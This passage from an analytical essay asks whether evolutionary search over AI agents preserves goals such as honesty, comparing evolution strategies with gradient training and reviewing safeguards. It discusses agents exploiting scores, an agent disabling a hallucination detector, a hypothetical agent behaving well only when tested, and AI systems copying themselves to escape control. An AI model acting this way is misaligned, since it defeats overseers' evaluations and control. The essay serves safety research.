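| Han and colleagues, groups | 3 or 6 rounds | 8 agents | Shared record | No, only imitation |
| Das and colleagues | 5 update tasks | No | Instructions, memory or tools | No |
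| Sahoo and colleagues | Up to 20 cycles | No | Revised answers | No |
| Wang and colleagues | 20 rounds | Several agents | Weights or memory | No |

The Darwin Gödel Machine's hallucination experiment had a population, inheritance and selection. But its score rewarded agents for not making up tool use, so it tested whether they would exploit a measure of honesty, not whether honesty would survive selection for something else.

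A decisive experiment could start with a coding agent that reliably reports which tests it has run. Researchers would evolve it on programming tasks and measure its honesty with separate tests that never affect its score. They would choose the honesty tests in advance, not by their results as SEABench did, and use the same evaluators throughout.

The experiment would need three groups of searches. In the first, agents with higher programming scores would be more likely to become parents. The second would be the same, except that the search would shuffle the scores among the agents before choosing parents. Some agents would still leave many offspring and others none, but only by chance. If honesty fell further in the first group than in the second, selection would be responsible for the difference. If it fell less, selection would be helping to preserve honesty.

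In the second group, a language model would still edit every agent to improve it, and might remove honest reporting because it takes time. Comparing this group with a third, which has shuffled scores and edits not aimed at improvement, would show how much drift comes from trying to improve the agents. Researchers should also retest the original agent throughout the experiment to detect any change in the tests or evaluators.

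As a further check, researchers could use the Price equation. They would measure the honesty of every agent and all its offspring, then calculate the covariance and mutation terms separately for each generation. This requires keeping the agents that the search rejects. Chen and colleagues likewise argue that comparing updates over time requires recording the rejected alternatives and which version of the evaluator judged them.

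The lineages would have to be long, because researchers could easily miss a gradual loss of honesty in a short search. Even in a long search, they would measure only behaviour. An agent like R could behave honestly whenever it recognised a test, and the researchers would then record no drift.

Each group would also need many independent searches, because agents in one search share ancestors and a single lucky lineage can take over. Suppose the final honesty rate varies between searches with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 16 searches per group, or 48 in total. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's cost of about $22,000 per search on SWE-bench, the searches would cost nearly $1.1 million. Simpler programming tasks could make the experiment much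 cheaper, and researchers could spend some of the savings on longer lineages.

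## Who controls selection

A fixed score controls the direction of evolution only while the search uses it to choose which variants to copy. Suppose the waste-paper team kept its scoring rule but let the robots build copies of themselves whenever they found spare parts. Every robot would still get a score, but those best at finding parts would have the most descendants. The fifth premise of the fixed-goal argument, that the designers keep control of selection throughout, excludes such cases.

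### Breeding and open evolution

In their paper *Evolvable AI* (Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, April 2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels contrasted two ways for AI to evolve. In a breeder scenario, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, as farmers do with crops. In an ecosystem scenario, nobody sets the criteria, and variants spread if they are good at surviving and copying themselves.

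More than 30 years ago, Tom Ray built Tierra, a digital ecosystem in which self-copying programs competed for memory and processing time without anyone scoring them. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports that some programs evolved into parasites, which skipped the computationally intensive steps of copying and took what they needed from their neighbours. The hosts evolved resistance, and parasites of the parasites followed.

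The self-modifying agents described so far all come from breeding. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry nevertheless think the Darwin Gödel Machine moves closer to an ecosystem, partly because its agents improve their own ability to write code. Boudry answers in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people chose the benchmarks that largely determine which agents reproduce. That seems right, since the agents cannot edit the rule for choosing parents.

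### Why AI may be harder to breed than cattle

*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains why breeding has worked well for farmers but might not work as well for AI. Farmers selected for traits, such as milk yield, that did not affect their ability to control the animals' reproduction. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people or escape their control.

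Boudry's counterexample is chess computers. Developers have selected them for strength for decades, and they now far outplay grandmasters but are no harder to control. However, skill at chess is useful only for playing chess. A coding agent practises on programs, tests and logs, and a laboratory uses the same kinds of material to control it. Boudry is right that ability does not create a wish to escape, but an agent can weaken control without one. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's hallucination experiment, for example, Agent 114 disabled a detector with an edit that could have been ordinary tidying.

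Farmers also bred animals for docility, which made them easier to control. A search that scores an AI system only on the coding tasks it solves does not select for docility, so the system's ability increases without a matching increase in docility to offset it.

*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) adds that breeders of complex AI systems have to judge the systems by their behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. A system that fails disastrously on one task in 100,000 would almost certainly pass a test of 1,000 tasks, then cause about ten disasters in a million real tasks.

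They also warn that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction selects for escape, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose each escaped agent makes ten copies of itself and defenders delete 99% of them, leaving an average of 0.1 surviving copies per agent. A variant that loses only 98% leaves twice as many, but both lineages still die out. The HUN-REN page calls for human control that is "absolute and complete", but this example suggests that defenders can succeed with less if they keep every variant below an average of one surviving copy per agent. The danger is that a variant that loses less than 90% of its copies appears before the others have died out.

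Boudry expects some AI systems to escape eventually and compares them to computer viruses, which defenders have contained for decades without a catastrophe. The comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because *The Selfish Machine*, which he wrote with the philosopher Simon Friederich, notes that most computer viruses copy themselves without mutating. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they exploited weaknesses in host computers to do so. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities, but the abilities could let agents leave a breeding programme and start evolving on their own.

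### Hendrycks's argument from competition

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks thinks people may lose control of selection even if no AI escapes. One premise of his argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development. Natural selection needs only variation, inheritance and differences in how well variants spread, and a competitive market supplies all three. Companies adapt AI agents to different uses, copy the designs that do well and drop the others. They also have a reason to cut back human oversight, because a company that checks every decision will lose business to one that doesn't.

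His other premise is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He accepts that it sometimes produces cooperation, as in ants, but argues that it won't in AI development. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, meaning they will have no motivation to cooperate with people. Some developers may build altruistic agents, but he expects selfish ones to outcompete them.

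Hendrycks illustrates this with two agents, one told never to break the law and the other told not to get caught. The second agent has all of the first agent's options plus some illegal ones, so he expects it to do better in general. Its advantage depends on the penalties. Suppose an illegal shortcut earns 100 and carries a 10% chance of a fine. If the fine is 500, the shortcut gains 50 on average, and selection by profit favours the lawbreaker. If the fine is 2,000, the shortcut loses 100 on average, and an agent that takes it does worse than a law-abiding one. Competition therefore favours selfishness only under some rules. People can change those rules, though Hendrycks fears that powerful agents would eventually stop them from doing so.

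### Boudry and Friederich's reply

Boudry and Friederich object that "natural selection" means different things in the two premises. The three conditions in the first premise cover any process in which inherited differences affect how many copies a variant leaves, including dog breeding. The tendency towards selfishness comes from blind selection, where no intelligent agent chooses which variants reproduce. Breeders of many kinds of dog wanted meekness and obedience. People often killed dogs that were aggressive towards humans, or kept them from breeding, so ruthless competition produced gentle dogs.

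This is a good objection to the inference from competition to selfishness. It does not show that directed selection is safe, and *The Selfish Machine* says so. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this definition, an army that selects AI weapons for lethality has domesticated them.

Boudry and Friederich also consider an agent that knows what its breeders want and hides its selfishness. They answer that this explanation assumes the selfishness it was meant to explain, and that a truly Darwinian version would need selfishness to build up over many generations without the designers responding. That limits what natural selection can explain, but it gives a laboratory little reassurance. R, the agent that waits until after the test to go to its charging dock, could arise from a single mutation in an agent that already understood its situation.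 Boudry and Friederich themselves remark that after a catastrophe, people would not be much consoled to learn that natural selection was not to blame.

The pressure towards selfishness that Hendrycks describes mostly disappears in a closed search, where a laboratory makes every copy and selects only by its own score. Agents do not compete for customers or profits, so selfishness spreads only if it raises the score. But the laboratory still has competitors. If they get results sooner by omitting a safety test, the laboratory may omit the test too, or lose its funding to one of them.

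In their reply, Boudry and Friederich hold the laboratory responsible for the agents it breeds. The laboratory can expect obedient agents only if it can recognise obedience and selects for it. Boudry thinks companies already do this, and cites models' rising scores on alignment tests. Those scores are some evidence of better behaviour, although R would also score well.

### How a closed search can leak

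In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that the comparison with domestication assumes central control. Even if a company selects for docility, platforms that use its systems may select for engagement, and markets may favour whatever is ready soonest. Boudry replies that these are still human choices, and that thousands of breeders with different tastes also produced the many kinds of dog. He may be right that this is not blind evolution, but the fifth premise requires the designers to do the selecting, using the score they chose. The premise can therefore fail when customers want something else, even if no system escapes.

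Suppose the waste-paper team has a fixed and perfectly accurate official score. P, the agent whose goal is to get waste paper into the bin, asks a person whenever it is unsure about a sheet. A new variant, T, pushes such sheets behind a cabinet. The inspectors in the test rooms always find the hidden sheets, so P scores 95 and T scores 90. While the search is closed, P leaves 5% more offspring.

The company then starts renting its robots to offices. To save money, it retires any robot whose customer cancels, and the search takes new parents only from robots still in service. P's questions irritate people, so only 80% of its customers renew. T never interrupts anyone and leaves the floor looking clean, so 92% of its customers renew. Nobody has changed the official score, but a robot's expected number of offspring now depends on both that score and whether its customer renews.

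| | P | T |
|---|---|---|
| Official score | 95 | 90 |
| Relative offspring from the official score | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| Share of customers who renew | 80% | 92% |
| Relative offspring after both stages | 0.84 | 0.92 |

T now leaves about 9.5% more offspring than P. If T starts as one robot in 1,000, its lineage makes up about 9% of the population after 50 generations, half after 76 and 90% after 100. In the closed search, its share would have fallen to about one in 130,000 by generation 100. P still has the higher official score, but T leaves more offspring once its renewal rate exceeds 84% (80% times 1.05).

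The average official score would fall from 95 to about 90.5 over those 100 generations, which might alert the team. But if other mutations meanwhile added ten points to every robot's score, the average would rise to about 100.5, and the team would probably think the search was going well.

A budget can cause the same kind of leak. If managers shut down any lineage that uses too much computing, robots that check their work less will survive more often. Harris would count such decisions as part of the score, but the team leaves them out of its official score.

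Some projects deliberately let outside forces control selection. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) describes Spore.fun, where AI agents compete and an agent can have two children when its market valuation reaches a set threshold. The paper presents the community's involvement as a way to keep the children aligned with the community's goals, but a high valuation may only mean that an agent is good at attracting buyers. *Embodied artificial evolution* describes populations of physical robots or artificial cells that control their own mating. The environment selects among them, and a task score can be used as well.

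Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that regulators can do little with the distinction between breeding and ecosystems until someone makes it measurable. One possible way to measure a leak is to compare how many offspring robots leave when they have the same official score and the same number of opportunities to reproduce. Chance will produce some differences, but if robots with higher renewal rates consistently leave more offspring, customers are doing part of the selecting.

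### Search without a fixed objective

Designers can also control copying completely and still have little control over what evolves. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) discusses open-ended search, which aims to keep producing new kinds of things instead of improving at one task. The score in an ordinary directed search usually measures what the designers want directly, but in an open-ended search it is often a guess about what conditions will lead to something valuable. A designer who hopes for general intelligence might reward only survival and reproduction, because those were enough for biological evolution to produce people.

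Suppose the team scored each robot by how different the room looked afterward from how every earlier robot had left it. Early robots might stack the paper or sort it by size. Later ones would have to try something else, such as shredding it or blocking the door with a desk. The team would make every copy and apply the same rule throughout, so it would satisfy the fifth premise. But it would violate the first, because a higher score would no longer mean that a robot served the intended goal better.

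Ecoffet and colleagues describe a tension between control and creativity. They compare a society where scientists study whatever they like and share everything with one where a central agency directs research and restricts what scientists can share. The free society will probably discover more, including unwanted weapons. The comparison illustrates the conflict, but a designer cannot use it to estimate how much a given restriction would reduce creativity.

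Ecoffet and colleagues also question whether agents should always keep the goals that selection rewarded. Reason presumably helped people survive and reproduce, but people have also used it to question their inherited desires and to value justice and creativity. They think much of what is good about humanity comes from this independence. An open-ended search might therefore produce an agent with better goals than its designers would have written down. This gives some designers a reason not to fix the goal, but it doesn't help those who have fixed it, because they need to prevent this kind of independence.

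### Would a superintelligence that had not evolved stop working?

Menezes, in contrast, argued in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (2016) that only evolution can keep a superintelligence active. His example is a puzzle with eight numbered tiles on a three-by-three grid. A program earns more utility, its measure of success, by ordering the tiles in fewer moves. If it could rewrite the rule that calculates utility, it could make utility infinite for every arrangement. No solution could then increase its utility, so the program would leave the tiles alone. Menezes thinks people could not prevent this, because a superintelligence would find a way around any protection they designed. Evolved superintelligences would remain active, but their drive to persist would override everything else and make them dangerous.

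The conclusion depends on whether the program judges the rewrite by the new rule, under which doing nothing is worth infinity, or by its present rule, under which the rewrite is worthless because the tiles would still be out of order. Menezes's argument therefore works against a program whose goal is the largest possible number, but not against one whose goal is to put the tiles in order. Even a program whose goal was the number might stay active to stop people from resetting it. His claim about protection is also too strong, because a system could be far better than people at almost everything and still be unable to break every safeguard.

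Menezes also suggests that better protection could make a designed superintelligence more dangerous, because the longer it took to rewrite its utility rule, the more likely it would be to start an evolutionary process first. He says nobody can estimate how likely this is, and the worry is much weaker if the system has no reason to rewrite the rule.

He is less definite about genetic programming, because programs there persist by solving problems that people have set. The same is true of a closed search, where the only way to leave offspring is to score well. A waste-paper robot that rewrote its own goal and stopped moving would collect nothing, so the search would discard it. The survivors would not need a drive to resist deletion. But once customers' renewals decide which robots remain in service, a robot can also survive by making itself hard for customers to give up.

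## Evolutionary search compared with gradient training

A laboratory that gave up evolutionary search would probably use gradient training to improve its agents instead, often on the same score. The agents could still exploit the score or learn the wrong internal goal. A designer therefore needs to know whether evolutionary search makes these problems better or worse than gradient training does.

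The most direct evidence comes from evolution strategies, a family of evolutionary methods that change a network's weights. Researchers have run them and reinforcement learning on the same language models with the same scores. The two methods move the weights by different amounts, but the experiments do not establish which is safer.

### How evolution strategies work

Gradient training calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the result and adjusts the weights accordingly. In reinforcement learning, this means making successful actions more likely. GRPO, the version Han and colleagues used, has one model answer the same question several times. It subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. GRPO then adjusts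 the weights to make the words of the right answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely.

Evolution strategies randomise the weights instead. Suppose the waste-paper team starts with a recogniser whose outline weight is 1.0 and whose whiteness weight is 0.4. The program makes four copies and moves each weight up or down by 0.1 (real programs draw the noise from a normal distribution). The evaluator scores each copy, and the program standardises the scores as GRPO does.

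| Copy | Outline weight | Whiteness weight | Score | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 12 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 8 | −1.34 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 14 | 1.34 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 10 | −0.45 |

The program then moves the original weights toward the noise that scored well:

new weights = old weights + α × (1/N) × Σ zᵢεᵢ

Here N is the number of copies, zᵢ is a copy's standardised score, εᵢ is its noise (+1 or −1 in this example) and α sets the size of the step. If α is 0.05, the outline weight falls to 0.978 and the whiteness weight rises to 0.445, so the search has started to move toward controller E.

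The program discards all four copies and repeats the process from the new weights, which none of the copies had. This differs from the searches described so far, where a high-scoring variant survives and becomes a parent. Evidence about evolution strategies therefore may not apply to a system like the Darwin Gödel Machine.

### Broad solutions and narrow loopholes

Evolution strategies score noisy copies of the current weights, so they maximise the average score across nearby weights. *Survival of the flattest* in digital organisms worked in a similar way. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (2017), by Joel Lehman and three colleagues, contrasted evolution strategies with finite differences, which estimate a gradient from tiny changes to the weights. In their experiments on a network of nearly 167,000 weights, evolution strategies found solutions that better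 tolerated random changes.

*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) argued that the two updates become the same as the number of copies grows. But it used the same noise for both methods, so it does not contradict the earlier result. The tolerance seems to come from large noise.

Averaging scores over noisy copies could protect against some loopholes. Suppose a loophole scores 10 but works only if one weight is within 0.01 of a particular value, and everything around it scores 0. An honest solution scores 5 over a wide range. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, copies centred on the loophole hit it about 8% of the time and average 0.8, so the search favours the honest solution. If the standard deviation is 0.005, the copies average about 9.5 and the search favours the loophole.

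A loophole can also work across a wide range of parameter values. If a recogniser uses only whiteness, any positive weight on whiteness ranks white objects first, so noise in that weight would do little to prevent E's mistake.

### Evidence on score exploitation

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, reported that evolution strategies exploited a score less than reinforcement learning did. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions concisely, and scored each answer only on how close its length was to that of the shortest correct answer. If the model was asked to name a primary colour, the shortest correct answer was "Red", so three meaningless symbols would score just as well.

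Some GRPO runs produced short strings of nonsense when the penalty for moving away from the original model was zero or very small. A larger penalty prevented this. Evolution strategies produced no nonsense even without such a penalty. Their average rewards were 0.889 and 0.919 for two settings, similar to GRPO's range of 0.867 to 0.911, which excludes the runs that exploited the score.

This is encouraging but thin evidence. Each setting had four runs, so the two averages for evolution strategies cover only eight. A method that exploited the score in a quarter of its runs would still have a 10% chance of showing no exploitation in eight. The task also had one obvious loophole, so it provides little evidence about exploits that require planning or an understanding of the evaluator.

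Qiu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning has more chances to find an exploit because it samples at every word. In their version of evolution strategies, each copy of the model has fixed noise in its weights and always outputs its most probable next word. They also suggest that an isolated exploit rarely has other good solutions around it. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them separately.

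A comparison with a different kind of evolutionary search gave mixed results. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built 72 simulated rule systems with known loopholes. They compared reinforcement learning with a search that used the model to mutate and combine written strategies without changing its weights. Both methods had the same number of attempts.

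Neither reinforcement learning nor evolutionary search consistently found more loopholes. In 32 systems based on real regulations, with later corrections removed, reinforcement learning found 61% of the known loopholes and evolutionary search found 53%. In 20 invented systems, both found about 52%. In 20 versions of those systems set in fictional worlds, reinforcement learning found 52% and evolutionary search found 59%. The loopholes found by reinforcement learning lasted longer when the researchers kept adding rules to close them.

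### Do evolution strategies damage other abilities?

The third premise of the fixed-goal argument is that whatever carries the goal survives further search. Experiments on forgetting, where training on one task damages an ability learned earlier, are relevant to this premise, although they do not measure goals.

*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares evolution strategies with GRPO, a gradient-based method, for training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown, a task in which the model combines numbers to reach a target. Under evolution strategies, the model's performance on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by about 10% from its peak and kept falling after progress on Countdown had nearly stopped. Under GRPO, it stayed stable.

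Abdi and colleagues also failed to reproduce the large accuracy advantage that Qiu and colleagues had reported for evolution strategies. For this model on Countdown, Qiu and colleagues got 37.3% with evolution strategies and at most 14.8% with GRPO, while Abdi and colleagues got 53.0% and 56.4%. Most of the change came from GRPO, which suggests that its performance depends heavily on how researchers set it up. How often it exploits a score could also depend on the setup.

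Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a model with four billion weights on four tasks in succession. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, tested four models and found much less forgetting.

| Study | Distance moved by the weights, relative to GRPO | Other abilities after evolution strategies | Other abilities after GRPO |
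|---|---|---|---|
| Abdi and colleagues | About 1,000 times | Common sense fell by about 10% from its best value | Stable |
| Hoy and colleagues | 87 to 107 times | General knowledge fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while instruction-following rose from 79.7% to 81.9% | General knowledge rose to 78.3%, while instruction-following fell to 78.4% |
| Ba and colleagues | 41 to 44 times | Mostly preserved | Mostly preserved on single attempts, but often worse over many attempts |

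Hoy and colleagues explain the large movement as a random walk. Most weights have little effect on the score, so selection doesn't push them in any consistent direction, but each update still adds a little noise to them. After T steps with N copies, the expected squared distance for d such weights is α²Td/N. In their experiment, α was 0.00075, N was 30 and d was about four billion. Taking the square root gives a distance of 86.6 after 100 steps and 173.2 after 400, and they measured 87.3 and 173.0.

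This drift has been measured, and it is the same kind that threatened P's handwriting constraint when the test rooms contained no handwriting. Idealised gradient training would not change a weight that had no effect on the score, but evolution strategies keep changing it. Using more copies or fewer steps reduces the movement. When Hoy and colleagues used 300 steps per task instead of 100, performance on earlier tasks became clearly worse.

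Large changes to the weights need not cause much damage, though. When Ba and colleagues undid the smallest changes, performance on the trained task held up until they had removed a large share of them. They attribute the forgetting that Abdi and colleagues saw to overfitting on a training set of only 200 examples. Hoy and colleagues also used 200 examples per task, so overfitting might explain some of their results too. Ba and colleagues still caution that evolution strategies may preserve abilities unevenly across tasks and repeated updates.

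Ba and colleagues also found that GRPO can make a model lose alternative solutions. In 15 of 18 comparisons, the model was less likely to find at least one right answer after GRPO training than before, whether it had 16 tries or 32. Evolution strategies slightly raised this chance on average. They cite a similar finding from *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026), which tested models with up to 32 billion weights.

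If rare safe responses behave like rare correct ones, evolution strategies might preserve them better than gradient training, but they might preserve rare harmful responses too. These experiments tested knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following, so they don't show how evolution strategies affect refusals or honesty.

### What a change reveals

Evolution strategies give designers little information about why a copy did well. With 30 copies, the search gets 30 overall scores, which do not identify the useful part of each copy's noise. Gradient training calculates a direction for every weight and can link that direction to particular answers. This link is not very precise in GRPO, a gradient method that gives every word in an answer the same credit.

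According to Hoy and colleagues' equations, very little of an update follows the gradient. For a simple sloping score, with 30 copies and four billion weights, at most about eight billionths of the squared movement in one step is in the gradient's direction. The rest is mostly noise, so a reviewer who compared the weights before and after the update would have trouble finding the part that affected the score.

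GRPO's changes are concentrated in fewer weights, but there are still too many for a person to read. In the same experiment, about 88% of GRPO's weight changes were close to zero, compared with 2% to 4% for evolution strategies. The remaining 12% of GRPO's changes amounts to nearly 500 million numbers.

Evolutionary search over code has a clear advantage over gradient training because a reviewer can read an edit and sometimes see exactly how it exploits the score. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), an AlphaEvolve user described a program that created a new type of list and changed the meaning of its length. Agent 114's edit to the Darwin Gödel Machine's detector was also readable. But reviewers can't always predict an edit's effects by reading it. The workflow that stopped refusing harmful requests looked like a sensible way to choose the best of three answers.

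Scoring a whole model can also be useful when designers care about how several answers fit together. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) used evolution strategies to improve the match between a model's answers and its reports about whether it knew them. Designers could perhaps use the same approach to reward a model for behaving consistently in tests and in ordinary use, though an agent like R would still pass if it recognised the ordinary-use cases as tests too.

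### More chances to find a loophole or to notice one

A population tries more variants at once, but the effect of one finding a loophole depends on the method. If one of 30 copies gets an enormous score by exploiting the evaluator and the other 29 score zero, standardising the scores limits the successful copy's score to √29, or about 5.4, however large it was originally. If α is half the noise scale, as in Hoy and colleagues' experiments, the update moves the weights only about 9% of the way toward that copy (0.5 × 5.4/30). If the loophole does not work at the updated weights, the next copies may miss it.

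An evolutionary search that keeps its top scorer would preserve the whole exploit and could pass it to offspring. GRPO also limits the standardised score, but it makes the exploiting answer more probable, so the model may produce it again. These differences follow from the update rules. To learn how much the differences matter in practice, researchers would need to count exploits under each method, using the same scoring function and number of attempts.

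A population can also make an exploit easier to notice, because one variant may score far above the others. This helps only if someone records the individual scores and investigates the outlier, and not if every variant has the same flaw.

Lehman suggested using diversity-seeking searches to produce unusual tests that might expose failures ordinary testing misses. He cited an experiment in which evolution found varied images that a neural network confidently misidentified. Designers could also test a gradient-trained system this way, so this benefit is not a reason to train the system by evolution.

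### Earlier versions for comparison

If P's handwriting constraint disappears, designers can search an archive like the Darwin Gödel Machine's for the first descendant that lacks it, then compare that agent with branches that evolved differently.

Evolution strategies normally keep only the current weights, but designers can reconstruct earlier ones from little stored data. Qiu and colleagues stored the random seeds that generated the noise instead of the noise itself. In a run of 100 steps with 30 copies per step, the starting weights, 3,000 seeds and 3,000 scores would be enough to rebuild every copy, apart from rounding errors. By comparison, storing one copy of a four-billion-weight model takes about eight gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

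Developers who use gradient training can save earlier versions at regular intervals, which is usually enough to compare an agent with its past. An archive of code also contains the rejected branches and a readable edit for each step between versions. Finding the edit that removed P's constraint might then take a few tests and an hour of reading. Comparing saved weights would narrow the search to the interval of training in which the constraint was lost, but wouldn't identify the change that caused it.

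## Safeguards and how much each one repairs

An archive can help designers find the edit that removed a constraint, but only after they notice that the constraint is gone. Other safeguards act earlier by limiting which variants the search can make, which variants it copies and which changes it keeps.

### Keeping the goal and the evaluator out of reach

The simplest safeguard is to let mutation change only what the designers want to improve. The evaluator, the test data, the archive and the rule for choosing parents can be kept on a separate machine that the variants have no permission to alter. This supports the fifth premise, that the designers keep control of selection. It also helps with the first, that a higher score means the system serves the intended goal better, because a variant can no longer raise its score by editing the evaluator or by deleting its target files, as a GenProg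 variant did.

The evaluator's inputs need the same protection. Agent 114's edit disabled the Darwin Gödel Machine's hidden detector because the agents' own code produced the markers the detector looked for. If the computer that ran the commands had kept its own log, the evaluator could have compared the agent's claims with it, and the edit probably wouldn't have raised the agent's score.

File permissions cannot stop a variant from influencing an evaluator that has to read the variant's output. For example, AlphaEvolve's programs beat the three-guards puzzle using only the questions they asked.

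Protecting the wording of the goal does even less. Controller E threw away a contract while following an unchanged instruction. The team could instead freeze the robot's recogniser, or put a checker at the bin with its own frozen recogniser to block any sheet with handwriting on it. Mutation could not break the checker, so the third premise, that whatever carries the goal survives, would hold for this constraint. But robot T pushes doubtful sheets behind a cabinet, where a checker at the bin would not detect them. Freezing the robot's recogniser would also prevent the search from improving it.

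### Restricting mutations to small changes in behaviour

Random changes to thousands of weights usually break a large neural network. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Mutations for Deep and Recurrent Neural Networks through Output Gradients*, proposed limiting how far a mutation can change what the network does, instead of how far it changes the weights. The method records the inputs that the parent meets during its test and compares the two networks' outputs on them:

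divergence = (1/I) × Σᵢ Σₖ (yₖ(xᵢ; w) − yₖ(xᵢ; w + δ))²

Here xᵢ is one of the I recorded inputs, yₖ is one of the network's outputs, w is the parent's weights and δ is the mutation. The simpler version picks a random direction for δ and adjusts its size until the divergence reaches a chosen value. This requires running the network again on the recorded inputs, but not another test in the environment.

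The more effective version scales each weight's mutation separately. It uses the gradient of the outputs, rather than of the score, to calculate how sensitive the outputs are to each weight, then divides that weight's mutation by that sensitivity. Suppose the waste-paper recogniser rates an object by multiplying its outline and whiteness readings by their weights and adding the results. If the recorded outline readings average 0.2 and the whiteness readings average 0.8, those averages are the sensitivities. A raw mutation of 0.04 in each weight becomes 0.2 for the outline weight (0.04/0.2) and 0.05 for the whiteness weight (0.04/0.8). Each then changes the average rating by 0.04.

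One form of gradient-based mutation solved a maze task significantly more often than ordinary mutation did, with networks of up to 101 layers or about a million weights. Adjusting only the overall size of the mutation did poorly on a smaller network in the same maze. In another task, networks that had solved it kept more of their performance after gradient-based mutations than after ordinary ones.

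"Safe" here means that a mutation probably won't wreck the network. The method could support the third premise if the recorded inputs included the situations in which a constraint matters. If the team added scenes with handwriting, the method would shrink mutations to the weights that control how the robot responds to it. Without such scenes, the method could do harm. In the example, it changed the outline weight four times as much as the whiteness weight, although outlines distinguish a contract from waste. A weight that affected only the robot's response to handwriting would have a sensitivity near zero, and dividing by that would produce an enormous mutation unless the program capped it.

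Small changes can also accumulate. If each of 80 mutations raised the robot's rating of contracts by 0.01, the total rise would be 0.8, though no single step would look alarming. Because the method compares a child with its parent, it would also preserve the goal of R, which behaves well only until the team installs it.

For agents made of code, designers could run the parent and its edited child on the same recorded tasks and reject the edit if the child's actions differ too much. They would have to compare actions because a measure of wording, such as the Goal Drift Index, can miss a reversal of meaning.

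### Tests that play no part in selection

Designers can withhold some tests from the search and use them only to check the variant they intend to accept. This does more to check the first premise than to make it true, since a variant that exploited a quirk of the search's own tests should do worse on new ones. Hiding the tests from the agents may also help, since Zhang and colleagues saw more exploitation when agents could read the checking code.

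A high score on repeatedly used tests can be misleading even when nobody cheats. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, let agents revise their own prompts, memory and workflows for 30 rounds. A "greedy" rule kept every change that scored higher on tasks drawn from a pool of 200. The researchers then measured performance on 300 other tasks that had not influenced these decisions. Across three benchmarks and two language models, an average of 45.59% of the accepted changes brought no improvement on the held-out tasks. Some of these changes may have been real improvements too small to detect with 300 tasks, but the greedy rule clearly accepted many changes that had scored higher by luck.

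A held-out test also loses value each time the team uses it to reject a finalist and try another, because the test becomes part of the selection. Suppose every finalist has a serious flaw, and the test independently catches it 90% of the time. The team has a 10% chance of accepting a flawed variant if it tests one finalist, and a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) if it tries up to ten until one passes. When a finalist fails, the team should therefore investigate the search before it tries the next one.

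New tests from the same source have the same omissions, so they could still miss E's mistake. R would pass any hidden test it recognised.

### Safety as a condition of entry

Designers often combine performance and safety in one score by subtracting a penalty for each harmful act. A variant can then make up for harm by performing better. Suppose a robot earns one point for each sheet of waste it collects and loses ten for each valuable document it destroys. A careful robot collects 60 sheets and destroys nothing, so it scores 60. A careless one collects 95 and destroys three documents, so it beats the careful robot with a score of 65.

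Raising the penalty to 15 lowers the careless robot's score to 50 and puts the careful one ahead. But the search is supposed to make robots faster. Once a careless descendant collects 120 sheets, it scores 75 even with the larger penalty, which again beats the careful lineage if that lineage has improved only to 70.

An entry condition removes this trade-off by excluding any variant that destroys a document in the safety tests, however much waste it collects. The search then uses the score only to choose among the remaining variants. Chen and colleagues make the same separation for self-evolving agents: evidence that an update is useful does not give permission to adopt it. The condition supports the third premise by ending any lineage that loses a constraint, and it supports the first by removing some undeserved high scores.

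The Darwin Gödel Machine used such a condition to preserve code editing, which is some evidence that the method works for an easily tested ability. Researchers have not shown that it can preserve honesty or caution.

The condition is only as reliable as its test. Suppose losing P's handwriting constraint causes harm in only one room in 1,000, and the entry test uses 50 rooms. The test then catches 4.9% of the agents that lack the constraint (1 − 0.999^50). Excluding them protects the constraint about as well as the 5% penalty in the earlier example, which left 20% of the population without the constraint. An entry test can also select for variants that behave differently during the test, as Ofria's did with his digital organisms.

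### Selecting less strongly

If extreme scores are often undeserved, designers could select less strictly. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) formalized this idea as the quantilizer, which chooses at random from the top-scoring share q of a trusted base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take. No action can be more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the expected harm from choosing among the top 10% is therefore at most ten times that of the base distribution, and at most 100 times for the top 1%.

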